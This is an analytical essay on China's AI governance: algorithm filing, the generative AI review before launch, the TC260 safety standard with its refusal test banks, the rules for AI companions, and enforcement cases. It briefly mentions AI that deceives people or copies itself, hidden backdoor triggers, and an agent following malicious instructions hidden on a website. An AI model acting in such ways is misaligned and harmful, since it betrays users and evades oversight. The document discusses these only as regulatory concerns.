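| Company, type of algorithm and filing number | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of how the algorithm works and what it is for | Yes | Yes |
| Self-assessment report | Yes | No |
| Training datasets and their sources | Yes | No |
| Declaration on biometric and other personal information | Yes | No |
| Internal policies on algorithm *anquan* | Yes | No |
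| The algorithm's code | No | No |

The public summary can contain very little detail. Weibo, a social media platform, explained in its entry for the "hot search" list that it adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could have guessed this. The entry for the Guangzhou app might similarly explain that the feed predicts viewers' interests from what they have watched, without revealing how much weight it gives to whether a viewer finishes a clip or whether the company wants to promote it.

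### Can a filing work like a licence?

Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a licence is permission an agency grants, after examining an application, to carry out an activity. A filing gives the agency information to use in later supervision. The 2022 rules contain both. Article 13 requires companies that provide online news to hold a news permit, and Article 24 lets a company start its recommendation service before it files. Departmental rules like these cannot create new licences.

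Chinese regulations use the word *bei'an* for filings with different legal effects. Article 5 of the rules on filing non-commercial websites bars anyone from running such a website without a filing, whereas the 2022 algorithm rules contain no such ban.

Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing. Liu sorts their views into four groups:

- Some treat it as a licence in substance, because officials have to confirm the information before an algorithm can properly enter the market.
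- Others see official confirmation, in which the state vouches for a company's status to the public.
- A third group sees only notification. The company tells the state what it is doing and remains liable for any harm.
- Liu and others call it a "factual act", meaning that the agency collects and stores information without directly changing anyone's rights.

The classification matters when officials reject a company's filing. An applicant who is denied a licence can ask for administrative review or sue, but Chinese courts generally do not hear challenges to official acts that do not affect the plaintiff's rights. Liu rejects the second view mainly because officials check the form of the papers and not their substance. Liu says filing is not a licence but wants stricter examination before launch, which would make filing much more like one.

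The Guangzhou app could lawfully run for about eight weeks before it received a filing number, because the company has ten working days to file and officials have another thirty to respond. A company that never files risks a warning or a fine.

Synthetic-media apps have less freedom over when to file because of the app stores. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules gives stores a part in enforcement, and Zhong Lun reports that the major ones began checking for filings before listing an app. Stores can also remove apps that have no filing. An app that most people would install from a store therefore needs its filing number before launch, even though the ten-day rule seems to allow filing afterward.

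Article 25 requires officials to accept complete papers and to reject incomplete ones with reasons. It does not let them reject a filing because they object to the algorithm itself. But an official who finds the section on risks too short can call the papers incomplete, and several rounds of corrections can delay a filing without a formal refusal. Lawyers at Zhong Lun have seen filings take more than two months.

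Most of the evidence suggests that officials rarely use this discretion to block ordinary algorithms. Bit Wise, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, concludes that the original algorithm filing was relatively easy and largely a formality. Article 25 requires officials to publish only the filings they accept, so outsiders cannot calculate how often they refuse one. The better-known dispute over whether China has a hidden licensing system concerns the separate generative AI filing, for which officials test the model themselves.

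Officials have stronger powers once a filing is in place. They can inspect the algorithm, order corrections by a deadline and require the company to provide data and technical help. They can also cancel a filing that a company obtained with false information. Filing an ordinary recommendation algorithm is therefore mainly a matter of registration, and the state exercises most of its control after launch. Filing works more like a condition of entry for synthetic-media apps that depend on app stores, which enforce the requirement.

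### How many algorithms companies have filed

The CAC publishes separate lists of recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis algorithms. The first figure below comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and the deep synthesis figures come from the South China Morning Post.

| CAC notice | List | New filings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, first list | 30 |
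| 20 June 2023 | Deep synthesis, first list | 41 |
| 18 February 2024 | Deep synthesis, fourth list | 266 |
| 11 April 2024 | Deep synthesis, fifth list | 394 |
| 12 June 2024 | Deep synthesis, sixth list | 492 |
| 5 August 2024 | Deep synthesis, seventh list | 487 |

Liu puts the deep synthesis total at 940 after the fifth list. The next two lists brought it to 1,919 by August 2024. According to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, the registry had 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025 and was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used more than 6,000 records of generative models, updated through November 2025.

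The CAC published its nineteenth deep synthesis list on 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. If the growth rate of early 2025 continued, the total number of filings would have been roughly 9,000 by then. This extrapolation does not give the number of distinct models, since a company like Baidu can file the same model more than once.

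These figures are separate from the Cyberspace Administration of China's count of filed generative AI services. They also exclude registrations at Beijing's Algorithm Registration Center, which opened in 2024 with Huawei's involvement. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* describes how the center registers intellectual property and advises companies on their filings.

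### How well the doctrine fits

The roles in the filing system closely match those in coordinated governance. The company assesses its own algorithm under its primary responsibility. The state records the result and can intervene later. The public sees a summary, and under Article 30 anyone can report a violation. Article 5 encourages industry bodies to write standards and guide their members, as the Internet Society of China has since done for recommendation algorithms. Neither the public nor industry bodies have a formal part in deciding whether to accept a filing.

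This match is weaker evidence for the doctrine's influence than it first appears. The abstract of *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an academic study of filing for generative algorithms, traces the system to a different official principle, the combination of an "effective market" and an "active government", which comes from Chinese economic policy. If the doctrine and this principle fit the system equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if either, guided the drafters.

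Other governments divide the work similarly without such a doctrine. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of many high-risk systems to assess the systems themselves and enter them in a database. China is more distinctive in how it decides which services must file. Its registry starts with influence on public opinion, whereas the European law selects systems mainly by their use in fields such as hiring, credit and policing. The doctrine can account for the roles in the filing system, but the state's wish to manage information is a better explanation of which services have to file.

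### Transparency for the public or information for the state?

The registry gives the public some information that is hard to find elsewhere. A user can learn that an app uses a recommendation algorithm, which company is responsible for it and roughly what it does. Researchers have gained more than ordinary users, because the lists amount to a census of the industry. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, for instance, combines the CAC's records into one spreadsheet to study China's AI competitiveness, and notes that no comparable list exists for the United States.

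The entries are nearly useless to someone who wants to know why a platform buried a post or cut a rider's pay. Liu finds that companies largely choose what to publish, because the rules do not specify the contents in detail, and that the resulting lack of information discourages people from taking part in governance. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and a full account of a ranking system would help spammers manipulate it. But a company could disclose how often its feed recommends harmful videos to minors without revealing how the ranking works.

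Sheehan and Du compare the registry with model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model and often report how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards let outsiders judge whether a system is biased. In the Chinese system, the government keeps the security assessment private and decides what counts as a risk.

The registry therefore gives the state far more information than it gives the public, but what officials can learn from it is also limited. They depend on what companies report, and the self-assessments could range from thorough to perfunctory. Officials may also have trouble understanding them. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

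In December 2022, Sheehan and Du argued that even a bare outline of the country's main algorithms would help the CAC find gaps in its knowledge and demand more information. The CAC has since demanded more for generative AI. Under Guangzhou's guide, companies filing a large model submit lists of blocked keywords, sets of test questions and working test accounts, including one account without the company's usual content filters.

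## The generative AI measures and the review before launch

The written filing requirement for a Chinese chatbot is nearly the same as for a short-video feed, but in practice officials question the chatbot before the public can use it, and the company may have to retrain the model until they are satisfied. The legal basis for this review is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 24 short articles that the CAC and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023.

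### What the measures require

The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including services based abroad. They cover both chat windows and programming interfaces (APIs), through which one company's software sends requests to another company's model. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice usually means blocking it.

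Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore give its staff an internal chatbot without filing it. The exemption applies regardless of a model's capability, which matters for severe risks. However, anecdotes that Bit Wise collected from industry insiders suggest that officials may still apply the measures to some products meant only for business customers.

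Article 4 sets five duties on content:

- Uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony, and avoid content such as incitement against the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods.
- Prevent discrimination when designing algorithms, choosing training data and running the service.
- Respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and do not use data or algorithms to compete unfairly.
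- Respect other people's health, reputation, privacy and similar rights.
- Take effective steps to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable, as suits the type of service.

The duty on accuracy asks only for improvement, so a chatbot that gets a fact wrong has not automatically broken the rules.

Articles 7 and 8 require a company to train its models on data and base models from lawful sources, and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. The company must also work to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of its data. If people label the data by hand, the company must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. Under Article 19, officials can ask a provider to explain where its data came from and how its algorithm works. A company that trains a model under the research exemption therefore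 has to account for that training once it opens the model to the public.

After launch, the provider is responsible for the model's output as a producer of online content, a role closer to a publisher's than a telephone company's. It must sign agreements with registered users, protect the information they enter, label synthetic images and video, guard against overreliance by minors, and handle complaints. A provider that finds illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter to the authorities.

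Article 16 divides supervision among departments for the internet, planning, education, science, industry, police, broadcasting and the press, each within its existing duties. It does not put any of them in charge. Bit Wise found, however, that only the CAC was responsible for enforcing the filing requirement.

### How a filing became a test

The review grew out of a single sentence, Article 17. It requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilize the public to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. The measures do not mention tests by officials or require companies to wait for approval. They set no deadline for a review or grounds for rejecting a model.

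The security assessment predates today's chatbots. The *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, traces it to December 2017 rules for online news and broader November 2018 rules for services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. The report describes concern about information content as a core starting point for these assessments.

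After the 2023 measures took effect, officials built a second procedure beside the ordinary algorithm filing. Chinese lawyers call the result a "dual registration system". Bit Wise's interviews with them, from spring 2024, give roughly this sequence:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing.
2. It prepares a second set of documents, including a security self-assessment, a user agreement, rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
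3. It gives test accounts to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials question the model, or outside agencies do so for them.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The provincial office announces the successful filing, and the central CAC later adds it to a national list.

Some of the lawyers thought that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought they only forwarded documents to the central CAC. Accounts also differed on whether a company starts the second procedure itself or waits for the CAC to ask. The CAC publishes nothing about the questions its testers use, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the questions would concentrate on content.

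Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers as observing that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's *anquan*. Both accounts could be true of different companies, since procedures were changing from month to month. For public chatbots, the test accounts and repeated rounds favour Sheehan's view.

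Because the review is not formally a licence, officials can keep asking for changes without issuing a refusal the company could challenge. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the review, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

Article 17 largely repeats the assessment and filing duties in the 2022 rules for recommendation feeds, yet officials insist on testing a company's chatbot while mostly accepting its own account of its feed. The doctrine of coordinated governance did not change between the two sets of rules, so it cannot explain the difference. Anxiety about what a chatbot might tell millions of people explains it better. The technology may also have played a part, since a company cannot write down in advance everything its model will say, so officials would learn little from paperwork alone.

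The CAC had accepted filings for 190 models by August 2024. It then accepted roughly 20 more a month until March 2025 and about 47 a month after that, reaching 1,245 by the end of October 2026. Officials must have become more efficient, hired more testers or spent less time on each model.

As with the algorithm filings, outsiders cannot work out a pass rate. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing, but academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

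### Full filing and local registration

A company needs the full filing to offer the public its own model or someone else's model that it has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples. A company whose app only calls a filed model can use a simpler process and register with the local CAC office. The CAC counts these 955 local registrations separately from full filings.

The distinction makes technical sense because fine-tuning can change how a model answers and weaken its earlier safety training, so the original test results no longer describe the new model well. Officials have much less to retest when an app sends questions to an unchanged model.

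Workload probably mattered too. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might reserve the thorough review for fewer, high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and lower companies' costs. The registration route reduces the work, but it does not sort services by risk. An app that gives medical advice through an unchanged model can register locally, while a fine-tuned chatbot that suggests recipes needs the full filing.

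Under the 2026 ethics measures, certain high-risk projects, including models able to steer public attitudes, need an additional review by outside experts. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), a company can skip this review if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review.

### The standard behind the test

Companies preparing for the full filing initially used TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The national standard appears in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

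The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five content duties in Article 4 of the measures. Based on these risks, a company must build a keyword library, a bank of questions to test the model's answers, and a bank of questions that the model should refuse. The minimum number of keywords and questions varies by risk group.

| Group of risks | Risks | Keywords for each risk | Test questions for each risk | Questions to refuse for each risk |
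|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| **Minimum for the whole library or bank** | **31** | **10,000** | **2,000** | **500** |

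The company updates the keywords at least once a week and the questions at least once a month. Its tests must cover every language and type of output the service offers.

The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, history, "heroic martyrs" and other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. This test keeps a cautious company from blocking every question that mentions Chinese politics, so it has to train the model to discuss the political system in a way that officials will accept.

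The main text requires at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to be free of the 31 risks. The pass rates for refusals and filtered training data carry less weight because they are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole document is a recommended standard, though regulators use it to manage filings. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

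In the 2024 version, TC260 told providers to guide models towards "positive" content and barred them from training on information that China blocks. It dropped both instructions in the 2025 version. TC260 had also told providers to suspend users who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, but it now lets companies choose the number. The new version adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and requirements for models that run on a phone or other device. The device must screen the model's output, keep safety logs and receive new keywords when it connects to the network.

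The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side all had to sign a report prepared in-house. The report could conclude that the company met the requirements only in part, provided it explained each shortfall, so a low score on one test did not automatically end the application.

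### One trip planner, two routes

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to release a chatbot that plans trips. It downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, and fine-tunes it on 60,000 text conversations about travel.

The start-up samples each source before collecting data from it, and again afterwards. It has to drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any of the first 29 risks. (The two risks about accuracy do not count here.) After filtering the data and training the model, it works through these tests:

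| What the start-up checks | Smallest sample | Required result | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 conversations | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, by software | 6,000 conversations (10%) | At least 98% acceptable | 120 |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
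| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 refused |

The start-up can check its own 60,000 conversations, but probably not the far larger body of text that the original developer trained the model on, since few developers publish their training data. TC260-003 required anyone building on another company's model to use one that had completed a filing. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but officials could still ask whether the model has a "lawful source" under Article 7 of the measures.

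The start-up then submits its documents, opens test accounts for officials and waits. After launch, it has to repeat its internal assessment whenever it makes an important update to the model.

Suppose a rival builds the same trip planner by sending each question to a model that has already completed the full filing. The rival does no training, so it has no training data to sample. It registers with the local CAC office and can probably launch sooner. It is still a provider under the measures, so it must handle complaints, protect users' information and deal with illegal output, even though it cannot retrain the model. If the model gives unacceptable answers, the rival can filter them, ask its supplier to fix the problem or switch to another filed model. If it fine-tunes its own model, it needs the full filing.

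The start-up's test results also show a weakness in the standard. Each pass rate is an average across many risks, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in the start-up's bank were about revealing personal information, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. The model could get all ten wrong and use up only ten of its 100 permitted failures.

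The same arithmetic applies to incitement to subvert the state. With the minimum number of questions, a model that failed every one on this topic would give about 25 bad answers, where 100 are allowed, and would answer about 12 questions it should refuse, where the limit is 15. It is hard to believe officials would approve such a model, so their own questioning probably affects the outcome more than the company's score does.

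### The same design for AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies extended the method to AI companions, in measures that took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They exclude customer-service bots, work assistants and study tools, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. The December 2025 draft had applied to all "human-like" AI, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), in the research organization Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

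A provider must assess the service and send a report to the provincial CAC office when:

- it launches a companion service or adds a companion feature to an existing one
- new technology significantly changes the service
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- a risk arises that could affect national security or the public interest
- the CAC or another department requires it in other circumstances.

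Every companion service needs an assessment at launch, however small the company, and the provider must assess it again when it reaches a user threshold. If the Hangzhou start-up added a character to its trip planner that chatted with lonely travellers every evening, it would need a new assessment before releasing the feature and another when the service reached 100,000 monthly users. Its rival would need the same assessments for the same feature, even though it only registered its original app.

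The report must cover how the provider recognizes users in crisis, how it protects children and older people, how long people use the service and how it handles complaints. Provincial offices review the reports in writing every year. They also share the information with other departments under Article 22, according to the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). App stores must check a companion app's assessment and filing before listing it, which gives them the same gatekeeping role they have for synthetic-media apps.

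Many of the duties address harms that the 31 risks barely cover. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. When users show signs of dependence, the service must remind them that they are talking to an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they have been using it. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

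The data rules for AI companions are also stricter. The general standard lets a company train on users' conversations if users can opt out in about four clicks. A company that offers companions needs separate consent before it trains on sensitive personal information, and Han Kun expects that companies that have relied on an opt-out will have to change their practice.

The political restrictions still apply to AI companions, which may not generate content that incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

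### Safety or political control?

The 31 risks can be sorted by what the tests for them mainly protect. Some could go in more than one row.

| Risks in the standard | Number | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subverting state power; harming national security, interests or image; separatism or undermining unity and stability | 3 | Political control |
| Terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; false and harmful information; other content banned by law | 4 | Public safety or political control, depending on the case |
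| Violence, obscenity or pornography | 1 | Public morals and protection of minors |
| Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other grounds | 9 | Fair treatment |
| Intellectual property; business ethics; trade secrets; unfair competition; other commercial violations | 5 | Fair business |
| Danger to physical or mental health | 1 | Personal safety |
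| Likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information and other rights | 6 | Personal rights |
| Seriously inaccurate answers, or answers that cannot help the user, in services such as medicine and finance | 2 | Reliability |

Even the political row includes some ordinary security concerns, such as protecting military secrets. What the mixed row covers depends heavily on who interprets its terms. A test for extremism might catch praise for a bombing, but Xinjiang's 2017 regulation on extremism also listed face veils and "abnormal" beards. A test for false information could stop a fake cancer cure from spreading, but it could also suppress a warning like Li Wenliang's. Wuhan police reprimanded Li, a doctor, for the warning he shared at the end of 2019 about the disease later named Covid-19.

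Political control is clearly the purpose of listing three of the risks and may be a purpose of listing four more. Most of the list would be familiar to company lawyers in Europe or the United States, where developers also test for bias, privacy violations and bad medical advice.

However, the standard does not give the risks equal weight. The eight risks in the values group make up about a quarter of the list, but they account for 64% of the keywords and 35% of the test questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. The rest of these keywords, and another 40% of these questions, concern discrimination. The standard assigns at least 20 questions to danger to a user's health, compared with 50 to harm to the national image. Since the officials' own testing also appears to concentrate on content, the review as a whole is probably more political than a count of the risks suggests.

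None of the 31 items is specifically about help with building weapons or attacking computer systems. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it included no test for any of them. The 2025 standard omits this passage. A careful company would still include questions about explosives under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws".

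The tests also evaluate what a model writes, so they are a poor guide to what an agent does. If the trip planner could book flights and spend a user's money, it could pass every test in the standard and still buy the wrong tickets or follow malicious instructions hidden on a hotel's website. The standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs after launch but sets no pass rate for resisting them.

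The review still gives the state some powers that would be useful against more serious dangers. Officials can use a model before the public does, demand changes and keep it offline until the company makes them. They could add tests for dangerous capabilities without changing the 2023 measures. But they would need different expertise for this, and under the current exemption they would see a model only when its developer was ready to offer it to the public.

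## Company responsibility and how it is enforced

Officials cannot read every answer a chatbot gives after launch. Under the principle of primary responsibility (*zhuti zeren*, 主体责任), the company does the daily work of preventing harm and answers for any failure. The same idea applies in factories and mines, where China's Work Safety Law pairs the employer's primary responsibility for preventing accidents with government supervision.

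Content rules in force since 2020 require online platforms to manage accounts, review posts and comments, monitor their pages in real time, and have procedures for emergencies and rumours (Zhong Lun, 2024). The law firm treats a service like ChatGPT as both a platform and a producer of content, so the service has the duties of both.

### Whom the company answers to

Suppose a video app generates a realistic clip of a restaurant owner hitting a customer without labeling it as synthetic. The CAC can act against the company over the missing label even if the owner never hears of the clip. To get compensation, the owner has to go to court. The company may also have its own ban on clips of real people, which it can drop whenever it likes.

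| | Whom the company answers to | What triggers it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary responsibility | Regulators | Failure to prevent or control a harm | Correction order, warning, removal or fine |
| Civil liability | The injured person, through a court | Harm and, in most cases, fault | Compensation or an order to stop |
| Self-regulation | Itself or an industry association | Breach of a rule it chose | Whatever the company or association decides |
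| Duty owed to users | The individual user | Breach of a user's right, such as deletion of personal data | The user can demand action and sue if the company refuses |

A company's primary responsibility does not by itself give users a right they can enforce. Users can complain to the company or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and officials decide whether to pursue the matter. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024) argues that China's generative AI measures offer the public little protection and serve largely to enable the industry.

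### Primary responsibility and meta-regulation

Dong and Chen (2024), in *Meta-Regulation*, offer meta-regulation as an "ideal alternative" to primary responsibility. According to the summary in *State, Society, and Market*, they see the existing model as concentrating on constraining providers. Under meta-regulation, the state regulates how companies regulate themselves. Officials set the aims and check that each company has a working system for meeting them, while the company designs the system. The algorithm filing sounds much like this, though, with its self-assessments and internal policies.

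A Chinese study of training data, *生成式AI训练数据的法律风险及其元规制*, also recommends meta-regulation, because it finds both self-regulation and direct government regulation poorly suited to such a fast-changing market. It proposes that the state guide developers to build data protection and ethics into their training data. Developers would use trusted sources, grade their data, assess its impact and test their methods in a regulatory sandbox.

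Meta-regulation and primary responsibility would require much the same paperwork, but they would differ when a company with a sound system still had a serious failure. Under meta-regulation, the regulator would mainly want the company to find and fix the weakness. Under primary responsibility, the regulator can also punish the company and its managers for the result. Chinese practice has elements of both, with more meta-regulation in the filing of recommendation algorithms and more emphasis on results in enforcement after launch.

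### The regulators' tools

Enforcement often begins with a summons (*yuetan*, 约谈), a meeting at which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong. The summons is not a formal penalty, so the company has little to appeal against. Officials can follow it with a warning, an order to correct the problem by a deadline, or penalties for the staff responsible.

Authorities can also name companies in public. In May 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Information Center listed 35 apps that had collected personal data without authorization or without needing it. The list included the chatbots of Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

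In more serious cases, officials can have an app removed from stores or shut it down. App stores also enforce some rules in advance. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

Regulators also run campaigns, in which offices across the country focus on one problem for a limited time. By 2 September 2026, a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and taken action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

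Companies did much of the campaign's work themselves. Beijing's office had platforms upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material, while Shanghai's pushed them to audit themselves. Large platforms expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, and the app stores of four phone makers rechecked apps they had already listed. The campaign's totals measure this activity, but they do not show how much banned material stayed online or how much lawful material companies removed by mistake.

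### Fines under the amended Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. For companies, the higher fines matter more than the new article on AI. The law sets one scale of fines for companies that fail to stop, remove or report prohibited content and another for those that neglect network security.

| Violation | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for responsible individuals (yuan) |
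|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited content:** basic violation | 50,000 to 500,000, optional | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Especially serious impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |
| **Network security:** basic violation | 10,000 to 50,000, optional | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to network security | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
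| Serious harm, such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Especially serious harm, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

Operators of critical infrastructure face higher fines than other operators in the two lower tiers of network security penalties. The maximum fine for a content violation has risen from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan. In serious cases, regulators can also suspend the business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence.

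Even so, 10 million yuan is only about $1.5 million, which would matter much less to a company the size of ByteDance than losing an app. Fines for personal data violations can be far larger. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover, and in 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan.

The amended law raised the maximum penalty but also confirmed that regulators can impose much less. It directs them to apply the general rules on leniency in the Administrative Penalty Law, under which a company that quickly corrects a minor violation before it does any harm should not be punished.

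### The labelling rules and the apps that broke them

The rules on labelling AI-generated content show how these powers work together. The CAC and three other agencies issued the rules and a mandatory national standard in March 2025, and both took effect on 1 September, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

China's labeling rules for AI-generated content require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is information in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and an identifying number for the content.

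Each company has its own duties as content passes from one to the next. In the restaurant example, the video app must add both labels to the clip. A user who posts the clip on social media must declare that it is synthetic. The platform must check the metadata and, if it finds an implicit label, warn viewers. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the clip as suspected synthetic content. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content, and must check the developers' labelling materials.

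The labelling measures are a normative document and cannot create penalties, so regulators have to punish violations under other rules. They began doing so less than three months after the measures took effect. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also shut down some apps. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that the CAC described its targets only as "a batch of" mobile apps.

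In February 2026 regulators turned to the people posting unlabeled AI-generated content, announcing penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Some accounts had invented incidents or impersonated public figures. Regulators also ordered platforms to inspect more content themselves.

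In the best-known case, on 28 April, the CAC named three ByteDance products after inspectors found that none of them labelled AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI measures and the labelling rules.

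Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed what the CAC called strict penalties on the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of those penalties. The CAC did not announce a fine on ByteDance or the removal of any of the three products. An official nevertheless warned that there was no room for compromise, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

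By early May, authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled AI-generated content, according to another AI-written summary in the OECD's monitor, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). That is about twice as many as in September's campaign against AI misuse, but the two counts must cover different periods or kinds of violation, so comparing them does not show whether labelling improved.

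Regulators treated a smaller company more harshly than ByteDance, taking its chatbot and image generator offline. The case was one of a set that the CAC published on 15 September. The Sichuan company's service, a mini-program inside the messaging app WeChat, had neither explicit nor implicit labels, and its exported files had no visible labels. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) adds that the company had skipped its security assessment, which may explain the harsher treatment.

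The same set of cases included a Jiangsu company that ran two websites that passed users' questions to other companies' models. It too had skipped the security assessment, but it received only a correction order and a warning, along with measures against responsible staff. HexCode also describes two companies that regulators fined, both for misusing personal data. One, a Chongqing property company, had stored the facial data of more than 5,000 customers without their separate consent.

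### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

None of these penalties compensates the restaurant owner. Courts handle compensation, and Zhao observes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they had reached differing results in AI cases. In one case, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise for itself or for the company. Another court found a provider liable after its chatbot invented a criminal charge against someone.

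On 7 September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). This normative document of 24 articles guides lower courts nationwide on how to apply existing law to disputes over AI.

Under Article 3, a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a law sets a stricter rule, as the law on defective products does. To judge fault, a court considers how autonomous and transparent the system was, how much harm it could do, what the company did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. It also considers how far the user could foresee and control the result. A company that had tested and labelled its output as regulators required would have useful evidence in its defence.

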